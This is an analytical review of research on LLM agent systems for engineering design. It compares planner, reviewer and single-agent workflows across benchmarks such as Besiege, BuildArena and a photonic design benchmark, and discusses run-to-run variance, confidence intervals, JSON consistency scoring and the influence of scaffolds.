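As with large schemas, splitting a design raises validity only if the system checks and retries each part separately. If a machine has four modules and each attempt at a module is valid 70% of the time, a machine built in one go is valid 24% of the time. Eight attempts at the whole machine therefore produce about two valid ones.

The planned workflow that Zhang and colleagues used for Besiege instead builds several versions of each module, discards the invalid ones and copies valid ones where necessary to keep eight machines in progress. With eight versions per module, at least one will almost always be valid, so only the last module is likely to make a finished machine invalid. Between five and six of the eight finished machines should then be valid, but they will be less varied than eight separate designs because some share their early modules.

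A planner can also choose a mechanism that can't work, and the builders may construct it anyway. Zhang and colleagues observed that a flawed plan can lead later agents to refine the wrong mechanism instead of replacing it.

Information can also get lost between the planner and the builder. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases this argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that rewriting a message can't add information about its source. A builder that receives only the plan therefore has no more information about the request than the plan contains. The argument is weaker for systems like the Besiege workflow, where the builders also receive the task.

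### Eight models with and without a plan

Zhang and colleagues tested how planning affected results on the throwing task, with eight candidates per model in each set-up. The table shows how many machines passed both the parser and the spatial check. We calculated the totals.

| Model | Single agent | Planner | Detailed planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
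| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| o3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 39 of 64 | 42 of 64 | 35 of 64 |

Planning changed which models succeeded more than it changed the overall rate of valid designs. Six models produced more valid machines with a planner, but o3 and Doubao lost almost as many as those six gained. The planned workflow produced only three more valid machines overall, even though it could discard invalid modules along the way and the single agent could not. Either the failures were not mostly independent errors in separate modules, or the extra steps introduced new errors.

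o3's new errors were all format errors, as its five invalid planned machines failed to parse. With the detailed planner, all eight of Doubao's machines failed to parse, while all eight of Kimi K2's parsed but failed the spatial check. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions are an extra burden for less capable models.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. If the machines were independent, a rise from three valid machines to five would mean little, but a fall from six to none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The machines may not be independent, though. If all eight follow the same plan, a bad plan can make them all invalid, and another run could give quite different results.

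The scores show the same pattern as the validity counts. With invalid machines counted as zero, the average score over all 64 machines was 2.6 for single agents, 2.3 with a planner and 2.8 with a detailed planner. Gemini's average rose from 2.3 to 5.3 and then 8.0, whereas o3's fell from 2.9 to zero and then rose to only 0.7.

The planned machines also fared worse in later revision. Zhang and colleagues added GPT-5 as a ninth model and had both workflows revise their machines, first in one round without simulation and then with simulator feedback. By our count, the number of valid machines out of 72 fell from 50 to 23 with a planner and from 44 to 35 without one. GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Kimi K2 accounted for most of the difference, losing all 22 of their valid planned machines.

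For eight of the nine models, the best final machine came from the workflow without a planner, so a designer who simulates every candidate and keeps the best would usually have done better without one. Claude was the exception because none of its unplanned machines survived revision. Gemini's planned machines were better on average, but the best of them scored 18.19, compared with 21.95 for its best unplanned machine.

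A good plan may still help a model that can't write one. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini's design reasoning to other models, those models built machines that looked more like catapults and often performed better. The machines weren't as good as Gemini's, because the models had to turn the idea into correct attachments and orientations themselves.

### A reviewer without a simulator

In the Besiege workflow, a reviewer inspects the finished machine before any simulation and lists possible faults, such as a missing support. Another model call then revises the machine. Zhang and colleagues ran the revision with and without the reviewer's report, starting from the planned machines.

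Of the 42 machines that were valid at the start, 28 were still valid after revision with the reviewer and 34 after revision without it (again our own sums). The whole difference came from Claude, which kept two machines with the reviewer and four without it, and Kimi K2, which kept two with it and six without. The other six models kept the same number either way. Llama 4 Scout lost all eight of its machines in both versions, so much of the loss came from revising without a simulator.

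The reviewer raised the average score of Gemini's valid machines from 5.67 to 8.18. But all three of o3's machines scored zero after its review, while one of them scored 9.24 without it. If invalid machines count as zero, the average over all 64 was about 1.2 with the reviewer and 1.3 without. A wrong diagnosis can spoil a working machine, and the reviewer had no measurements to test its diagnosis against.

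Reviewing a design during construction may work better. *CADForge* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a CAD model part by part from a single image. Without its review agent, mistakes often accumulated from step to step. The task also supplies a picture of the target, which the Besiege reviewer lacked.

### Four systems that report gains

Several studies report much larger benefits from dividing the work, including those on load-bearing parts and material layouts. Two others are *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tested its system on engineering problems such as scheduling and resource allocation, and *Generative Ontology* (Cheung, 2026), which used several agents to design board games. Each study also made other changes when it added agents.

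| Study | Measure | With agents | Without | Also different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | Mean iterations to a valid part | 4.44 | 10.77 | reviewers |
| Park and Chung | Successes on the hardest of three problems | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | retries, code execution, sample code, extra instructions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Feasible solutions, GPT-4o | 64.15% | 7.55% (best earlier agent) | verifier, specialised prompts, repeated correction |
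| Cheung | Consistency errors per game | 0.00 | 5.03 | schema, examples of existing games, validation |

Berger and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to planning. But the version without a planner also lacked the reviewers, and its single agent had to work from the raw output of the stress analysis. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the reviews. Each iteration also takes more model calls with four agents than with one, so fewer iterations may not mean fewer tokens.

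The statistics also contain errors. The paper uses Welch's t-test to compare set-ups with 80 runs each, and reports t = −3.17 with 13.39 degrees of freedom. In this test, the degrees of freedom can't be lower than the size of the smaller group minus one, which is 79 here. 13.39 degrees of freedom would mean that at least one group had 14 runs or fewer. The paper's averages and standard deviations, with 80 runs each, give t = −4.95 and about 120 degrees of freedom. The standardised difference between the groups is then 0.78 instead of the reported 1.03.

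The averages are hard to reconcile with the method. Each run could last at most ten iterations, yet the average without a planner is 10.77. The standard deviation with a planner is 5.36, but runs of one to ten iterations with an average of 4.44 can't have a standard deviation above about 4.4. The experiment may have used a different limit or counted iterations in another way. All four models needed fewer iterations with the full system, with the smallest drop for Gemini 3 Pro (4.0 to 2.5) and the largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.0 to 4.5). The planner therefore probably does reduce the number of iterations, but the reported size of the reduction is unreliable.

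A separate test in the same paper is more informative because it kept the planner and removed only the physics tools. With the tools, 49 of 83 designs (59%) reached the target safety factor, compared with 6 of 27 (22%) when reviewers could judge only the part's appearance.

*CADSmith* (2026) compares a system made up of a planner, coder, judge and refiner with a single call to Claude Sonnet on 100 designs. The average Chamfer distance to the target fell from 28.37 with the single call to 0.74 with the full system, mainly because the full system avoided a few very bad mismatches. The only other version tested removes images from the judge's input, so the planner's share of the gain is unknown.

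**Material layouts.** Park and Chung ran TopOptAgents and a single call to GPT-5.4 Thinking ten times on each of three problems. The single call always solved the easiest, a standard beam that appears in many tutorials. On a less common beam, the single call succeeded eight times and TopOptAgents ten times, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was large only on an L-shaped bracket, where the goal was to minimise stress. Published code for such problems is scarce, and the stress calculation is unreliable at the inner corner.

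On the bracket, TopOptAgents needed up to 12 retries. If GPT-5.4 had a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would succeed at least once in 13 attempts about 75% of the time, close to the 80% that TopOptAgents achieved. Estimates of this kind tend to be optimistic, but retries could still explain much of the gain.

TopOptAgents also had help that the single call lacked. It could run its code and read the errors, and its coding agent started from a working script for a simpler beam. For stress problems, the system added instructions from published research to the first agent's input, lengthening it from an estimated 737 tokens to 5,834. However, its agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o-mini for the problem description and GPT-4.1-mini for the plan. The system as a whole therefore made up for its weaker models, but Park and Chung didn't test it without the planner.

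**Engineering problems.** Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as feasible if it met every mandatory constraint. Programs checked this first, then human experts. On 53 problems, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced three feasible solutions with a single call per problem and 34 as part of EngiAgent. EngiAgent used about 25 times as many tokens, 172,000 per problem compared with 7,000.

Extra tokens can't explain the whole gain. Two earlier agent systems used even more tokens with GPT-4o, about 181,000 and 280,000 per problem, and solved only two and four of the problems. However, those systems were designed for machine-learning experiments and mathematical modelling, so they were not well suited to this test. A third system produced numerical answers to 62% of the problems, but only 6% were feasible, which shows why feasibility is the stricter measure.

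EngiAgent's planner extracts the variables, constraints and goals from the problem text. Zhou and colleagues did not test the system with only the planner removed. Either removing the verifier, which compares the model's formulation with the original problem, or replacing the specialised prompts with minimal ones caused a large drop in feasible solutions.

Another experiment compared two ways for the system to handle early mistakes. In the fixed-order version, the agents work in a set sequence and start over after a bad result. In the full version, a coordinator decides which agent should correct the fault. Across three models, the fixed-order version solved 82 of 159 cases and the full version solved 101, with about the same number of tokens overall. Returning the work to the agent that made the mistake seems to help, which fits the concern that later agents otherwise build on the mistake.

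**Board games.** Cheung tested four set-ups with Claude Sonnet 4, each on 30 designs. The unconstrained model averaged 5.03 consistency errors per game, such as a deck-building game with no cards. Using a single agent with no plan and validating its output against a schema reduced this to 0.10, and the designs contained 100% of the required details. Adding rules about which components each mechanism needs eliminated the errors, but the designs then contained only 83% of the required details. The full system, with five specialised agents and examples of existing games, brought this back to 100%.

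The zero-error result depends on the checker. When Cheung compared the full system's designs with published games, the same 30 designs averaged 1.27 errors.

The agents mainly improved the quality scores. The same language model that wrote the games assigned these scores, and nobody played the games. Strategic depth and fun rose clearly compared with a single agent under the same rules, but much less compared with the unconstrained model. Dividing the reported tokens per game by the tokens per "fun point" gives the unconstrained model a fun score of about 7.8 out of 10, while the full system scored 8.07. Most of the agents' gain therefore made up for points lost under the rules, and it took about 8.5 times as many tokens.

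### Comparisons with similar budgets

Fairer tests give a single agent and a group of agents the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* did this with questions that require several facts, and found that a single agent matched or beat groups across three model families. *PACE* (2026) made a similar comparison at several budgets. With 100 reasoning tokens, a debate between agents scored 0.077 higher than one agent, but that budget cut off the reasoning of both. The single agent led by 0.012 at 500 tokens, and by 0.023 to 0.035 from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. These tasks have a short answer and no parts to assemble, so the result may not carry over to design.

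Planning made no measurable difference in *STEMGym* (2026), which tests agents that operate an electron microscope. Removing the planner left the average score for finding defects at 0.283, though scores varied too much to reveal a small effect.

Tools can have a clearer effect than extra agents. *CADFather* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilds CAD models and can call ordinary programs to propose shapes. Removing those programs while keeping every budget the same raised the share of invalid models on one test set from zero to 12%.

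The most direct evidence for guidance comes from *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, in which Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to design a 400-volt battery pack with as much capacity as possible within limits on size and temperature. In all three set-ups, the model could try up to 30 designs and received the results of numerical checks.

| Set-up | Valid final designs | Mean capacity | Mean number of designs tried |
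|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repair loop | 29 of 30 | 72 Ah | 9.1 |
| Same agent, told to plan and monitor its progress | 30 of 30 | 106 Ah | 9.1 |
| Separate agent reviews progress and suggests a strategy | 30 of 30 | 141 Ah | 9.4 |

Nearly all designs were already valid, so guidance could only improve their quality. It nearly doubled the average capacity without more design attempts. The separate agent used extra tokens, which weren't controlled for in the study, and the study tested only one problem and one model.

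The designs suggest that the guidance helped by leading the supervised loop to add cells in parallel more often. The extra cells store more energy and also keep the pack cooler, because each cell carries less current and its heat falls with the square of the current. The plain loop more often kept the cells cool by spacing them further apart, which leaves room for fewer cells.

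## Differences between model families and between runs

In the Besiege experiments, a planner helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and hurt o3, and the construction tree helped Llama 4 Scout far more than it helped Gemini. A validity rate therefore describes a particular model in a particular scaffold. It also depends on chance, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same prompt. With only a few runs, chance alone can produce a large gap between two models.

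### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of producing a valid design on each run. If k of n designs are valid, the observed rate k/n will usually differ somewhat from p. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical formula, gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

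(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where r = k/n and z = 1.96. Over many studies, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

For five valid designs out of eight, r is 0.625, z²/2n is 0.240 and z²/n is 0.480. The term after the ± sign is 0.413, so the interval is (0.865 ± 0.413) / 1.480, or 31% to 86%. The table shows the same calculation for other counts.

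| Valid designs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% to 32% |
| 5 of 8 | 63% | 31% to 86% |
| 7 of 8 | 88% | 53% to 98% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 0 of 64 | 0% | 0% to 6% |
| 5 of 64 | 8% | 3% to 17% |
| 55 of 64 | 86% | 75% to 92% |

In the planned throwing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro built five valid machines out of eight, and DeepSeek-V3 built seven. If both had a true validity rate of 75%, a gap at least that large would appear in about 38% of such comparisons. However, chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 55 of 64 and 5 of 64.

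Detecting a small difference between models takes far more runs than detecting a large one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 80%, a study needs about 80 runs of each model. For 90% and 95%, it needs about 430 runs of each.

The formula assumes independent runs, so the interval is too narrow for machines that share a plan. The interval also applies only to the task the model attempted, so 64 runs of one bridge task give little information about rockets.

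### Nine models in one workflow

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BuildArena*, ran each model 64 times on each task, which is enough to show large differences clearly. The tasks, also set in Besiege, are to build vehicles, bridges and rockets at three levels of difficulty. The model adds one block at a time, and a program that reproduces the game's geometry rejects illegal steps and returns the reason. Finished structures therefore have no collisions, and the success rate measures function, such as whether a bridge holds a minimum load.

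Each of the nine models filled every role, from planner to builder, in the same planner workflow. Most are 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. The table shows success rates for four of the nine combinations of task and level.

| Model | Easy bridge | Easy vehicle | Hard vehicle | Medium rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 26.6% | 10.9% |
| Grok-4 | 46.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 31.2% |
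| Seed-1.6 | 45.3% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 9.4% | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.7% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 25.0% | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 23.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-3 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Claude-4 | 7.8% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 had the highest success rate on eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the medium rocket, where Grok-4 succeeded 20 times and GPT-5 seven times. The intervals for their success rates are 21% to 43% and 5% to 21%, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 100.

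The ranking of the models below GPT-5 changes more from task to task. Claude-4 came last on the easy bridge, third on the easy vehicle and second on the hard vehicle. Its bridges had eight parts on average, compared with 40 for GPT-5's, so many of them may have been too small. A simple vehicle needs fewer parts than a bridge, and most models built theirs with about ten.

A model's developer was a poor predictor of its score. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, scored 45 points apart on the easy bridge, and GPT-4o scored much closer to the models from ByteDance (Seed) and xAI (Grok).

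Very hard tasks don't show which weak models are better. On the hard bridge, seven of the nine models never succeeded, which is compatible with any true success rate up to 6%. Low counts also make it hard to tell whether a model has improved. Xia and colleagues gave three models an extra agent to analyse their failed rockets. All three had started at 0 successes out of 64, and in later rounds they had zero, one or two. Xia and colleagues describe this as a modest but meaningful gain, but it is also compatible with no improvement.

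### Six models designing flexible robots

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, had models design continuum robots, which bend along their whole length instead of at a few rigid joints. The model writes each design as a file for the physics simulator MuJoCo. A program checks whether the robot is stable, a second model call criticises the design, and the first model can revise it up to eight times. A learning algorithm then tries to train each valid robot to perform its task.

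Six models each designed 15 robots that had to move across flat ground.

| Model | Valid robots | Robots that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 of 15 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 15 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 15 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0 of 15 | 0 |

There is reasonably good evidence that GPT-5 produces valid robots more often than Claude, since a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A gap as large as the one between GPT-5 and Gemini would occur by chance 10% of the time. Gemini and Claude are indistinguishable on validity, with intervals of 48% to 89% and 42% to 85%, respectively.

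None of Gemini's 11 valid robots succeeded, although the same model built some of the best catapults in Besiege. Chen and colleagues consider validity the better basis for comparing models because success also depends on luck in the learning stage. These models are also from 2024 and 2025, and the comparison covers one of the study's 14 tasks.

### Current models on photonic design

A more recent physics design benchmark, published by Momeni and colleagues in November 2026, tested 11 configurations of model and scaffold on 16 open-ended tasks. GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code produced the fewest valid designs (2), and GPT-6 Astra in Codex produced the most (16). Valid designs score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 matches a fixed reference value, and invalid designs score 0.

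| Model | Scaffold | Mean score | Tasks that met the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 0.510 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 0.429 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 0.393 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 0.326 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 0.316 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | mini-SWE-agent | 0.216 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 0.195 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Code | 0.184 | 1 |
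| Muse Wonder | Muse Code | 0.172 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (maximum reasoning) | mini-SWE-agent | 0.098 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (high reasoning) | Claude Code | 0.061 | 1 |

These models differ clearly in how often their designs are valid, but hardly at all in how often they meet the performance targets. Of 176 designs, 107 (61%) were valid and 17 (10%) met the targets.

Some of these comparisons hold the scaffold constant. Five models used Claude Code and scored from 0.061 to 0.429. The three OpenAI models all used Codex and scored from 0.195 to 0.510, so the spread within one family was nearly as wide as the spread across developers. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra cost about $37 per task, compared with $5 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

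Different models broke different rules. GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code violated geometry rules on 14 of the 16 tasks. Muse Wonder had geometry faults on seven tasks and electrical faults on six, whereas Gemini 4 Argon most often exceeded physical limits, which it did on seven tasks. A check that catches most of one model's errors may therefore catch few of another's. GPT-6 Astra also made many errors, and the evaluator returned diagnostics on 148 of its intermediate tests, but the model had corrected every disqualifying fault by the time it submitted.

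In the benchmark's other ten tasks, the model has to rebuild a device from a published paper. All 110 submissions were valid, so the large differences in validity disappeared when the models had a design to follow. GPT-6.1 Sol outscored Opus 5.5 on these tasks, 0.399 to 0.347, although it scored lower on the open-ended ones.

### Three runs of one model

Momeni and colleagues ran Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code three times. The mean score over all 26 tasks was 0.316, with a standard deviation of only 0.011 between runs, but scores on individual tasks varied much more.

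| Open-ended task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-channel wavelength splitter | 0.133 | 0.080 | 0.343 |
| Eight-channel wavelength splitter | 0.340 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Ring filter, first version | 0.353 | 0.149 | 0.383 |
| Eight-mode quantum projector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 16 open-ended tasks | 0.316 | 0.288 | 0.325 |

The averages are stable because chance variation on different tasks largely cancels out. If the 16 tasks varied independently by the amounts observed, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.018, compared with the observed 0.020.

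This gives a rough test for the ranking of the 11 configurations, most of which ran only once. If every model varies as much as Sonnet, the difference between two single-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so a gap below about 0.055 could easily be chance. By that standard, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are tied, as are Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, and the four models from Gemini 4 Argon down to Muse Wonder. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is larger than chance would usually produce. These comparisons are uncertain because the estimate of variation comes from only three runs of one model.

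Sonnet produced valid designs for 11, 12 and 12 of the 16 tasks in its three runs, or 73% overall. Ten tasks had a valid design every time, three never did, and three did in some runs. If every task had the same 73% chance, only about six would have had a valid design every time, and failing all three runs would have been rare. Further retries would therefore help Sonnet mainly on the three tasks where its results varied.

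Chance matters most when models' scores are close. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models on 200 questions, with accuracies from 72.2% to 81.5%. When one run per question was repeatedly drawn at random, 29.3% of the draws ranked the models differently from the full data. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents trade in a simulated marketplace, differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model explained the remaining 35.2%. Averaging a model's scores over k runs divides the variance due to chance by k.

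Given the same prompt, a model can succeed on one run and fail on another even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. Xia and colleagues ran Seed-1.6 on the easy bridge 64 times at each of three temperatures, and it succeeded 28 times at 0, 29 times at 0.5 and 27 times at 1. Tiny rounding differences on the servers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and because each bridge took about 78 model calls, an early difference can grow over many later calls.

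These success rates also provide a baseline for judging whether feedback helps a model repair its designs. Xia and colleagues gave Seed-1.6 the simulation results for 18 of its failed bridges, and 13 passed after one revision. One fresh attempt at each bridge, at the usual 45% success rate, would have produced about eight passes, so the feedback probably helped. After four revisions all 18 passed, compared with about 16 expected from four fresh attempts each.

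### Consistency of JSON records

A schema validator checks one record at a time, but an application may also need the same request to produce the same record each time. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, all at Amazon Web Services, developed a measure for this. STED stands for semantic tree edit distance. It treats each record as a tree of fields and pairs up the branches of two trees so that turning one tree into the other costs as little as possible. The order of fields doesn't matter, and a change from `user_name` to `userName` costs little. At each level of the tree, the similarity is

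1 − min(1, (cost of paired branches + 0.1 × difference in number of branches) / number of branches in the larger tree)

In tests on altered records, STED similarity was much more sensitive to changes in structure than to changes in content. It fell to zero when some fields were moved into nested groups, though only to 0.856 when every field was renamed with a synonym. It averaged 0.981 when values were reworded and 0.954 when their meaning changed. STED is therefore poor at detecting wrong values, which are more common than structural errors in current models' JSON.

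A second formula turns the similarities from repeated runs into a consistency score:

(1 / (1 + 2s))²⁰

Here s is the standard deviation of the similarities, divided by the largest standard deviation possible. The exponent makes the score fall steeply as s rises, from 0.67 when s is 1% to 0.15 when s is 5%, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the records agree. The formula measures only the spread, so if every similarity were equally low, the score would still be a perfect 1.

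Wang and colleagues tested six models, all now outdated, on 75 JSON tasks. Each model answered every task ten times at each of nine temperatures. The table shows scores averaged over all temperatures.

| Model | Consistency of structure | Consistency of content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.999 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.946 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.829 | 0.289 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.770 | 0.423 |
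| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.734 | 0.336 |
| Nova Pro | 0.728 | 0.340 |

All six models kept the structure more consistent than the content. The Claude models alone span almost the whole range of structural consistency, which also suggests that the family matters less than the particular model. Higher temperatures generally lowered consistency. The combined score fell from 0.717 at temperature 0.1 to 0.581 at 0.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 0.674 to 0.428 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

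Consistent output can also be invalid, as when a model omits the same required field every time. *Object Aligner* (2026), which presents a rival measure, says that STED has no settings for individual fields and returns a single number. A developer therefore can't give an invoice total more weight than a comment, or learn from the score which field varied.

### Changing the scaffold

Momeni and colleagues tested the scaffold's influence by running two models on the 16 open-ended tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a third-party scaffold. GPT-6.1 Sol had a mean score of 0.379, compared with 0.393 in Codex, and produced 13 valid designs instead of 14. Sonnet 5.5 had a mean score of 0.341, compared with 0.316 in Claude Code, and produced 12 valid designs instead of 11. Both differences in score are small enough to be chance. The clear difference was in token use, which was 63% lower in mini-SWE-agent for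 GPT-6.1 Sol and 38% lower for Sonnet.

Some tasks changed a great deal, but Sonnet's repeated runs show that variation between runs could explain many of these changes. With mini-SWE-agent, two designs that had been invalid in run 1 became valid, and one that had been valid became invalid. The third Claude Code run showed the same three changes from run 1. The four-channel splitter stands out because Sonnet scored 0.802 on it with mini-SWE-agent, far above its three scores in Claude Code (0.080 to 0.343). This task accounts for more than the whole gain in the mean.

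With the larger budget of four hours and 60 tests, GLM 5.3 Flash produced six valid designs instead of three, its mean score rose from 0.098 to 0.150, and its average cost per task rose from $1.82 to $3.23. All three tasks where validity changed went from invalid to valid, which would happen one time in eight if each were equally likely to go either way. GLM often left the extra budget unused. On three tasks it never called the evaluator in the four-hour run, though it had in the shorter one, and all three designs were invalid.

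Bigger changes to the scaffold have much bigger effects. When Xia and colleagues had Seed-1.6 build the easy bridge with a single agent instead of the five-role workflow, its success rate fell from 45.3% to 22.6%, and the geometry program rejected 44.7% of its actions. With only a guidance agent and a builder, it succeeded 4.7% of the time. The advantage of the full workflow was less consistent on harder tasks. Adding an example of one strong bridge to the prompt also lowered GPT-5's success, from 55 of 64 attempts without it to 42. Xia and colleagues suggest that models copied the example instead of working out their own design.

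GPT-5 produced valid continuum robots every time with the full system and none when Chen and colleagues removed the physical stability check. Replacing other scaffolds with Mini-SWE-agent made little difference, perhaps because they all gave the models the same evaluator and time limit.

The required output format can also matter more than the choice of model. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPToolBench 1.2*, gave 42 model deployments five requests for particle physics software. When the models wrote the software's own commands, 21 of 210 answers passed. When they filled in a JSON record that a program turned into commands, 159 passed, and 41 of the 42 deployments improved their mean score. Eleven deployments went from no passes to five out of five. The scoring favoured JSON because it ignored code fences only in that format. In a subset of 17 deployments where both formats were treated equally,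 11 of 85 command answers and 72 of 85 JSON answers passed.

Leaderboards for coding agents allow a broader estimate. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, treats an agent's ability as a sum:

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

The pair effect is what a model gains or loses in one particular scaffold. If the pair ran only once, the effect also includes chance. Bulut applied this analysis to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. The intervals are wide, at 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. The shares were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, at 88%, 8% and 4%.

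These shares depend on which agents are on the leaderboard. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved rapidly over that period, so the models differ greatly. Between two models of the same generation, the choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But chance variation in a single run was 0.133, or two tasks, so this difference is uncertain.

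A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. Bulut cites an agent from the software company EPAM that solved 53% of the SWE-bench problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best result for that model. With GPT-4o, the same agent solved 26%, while two other scaffolds solved 38% to 39%. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the new model in the scaffold they will use.
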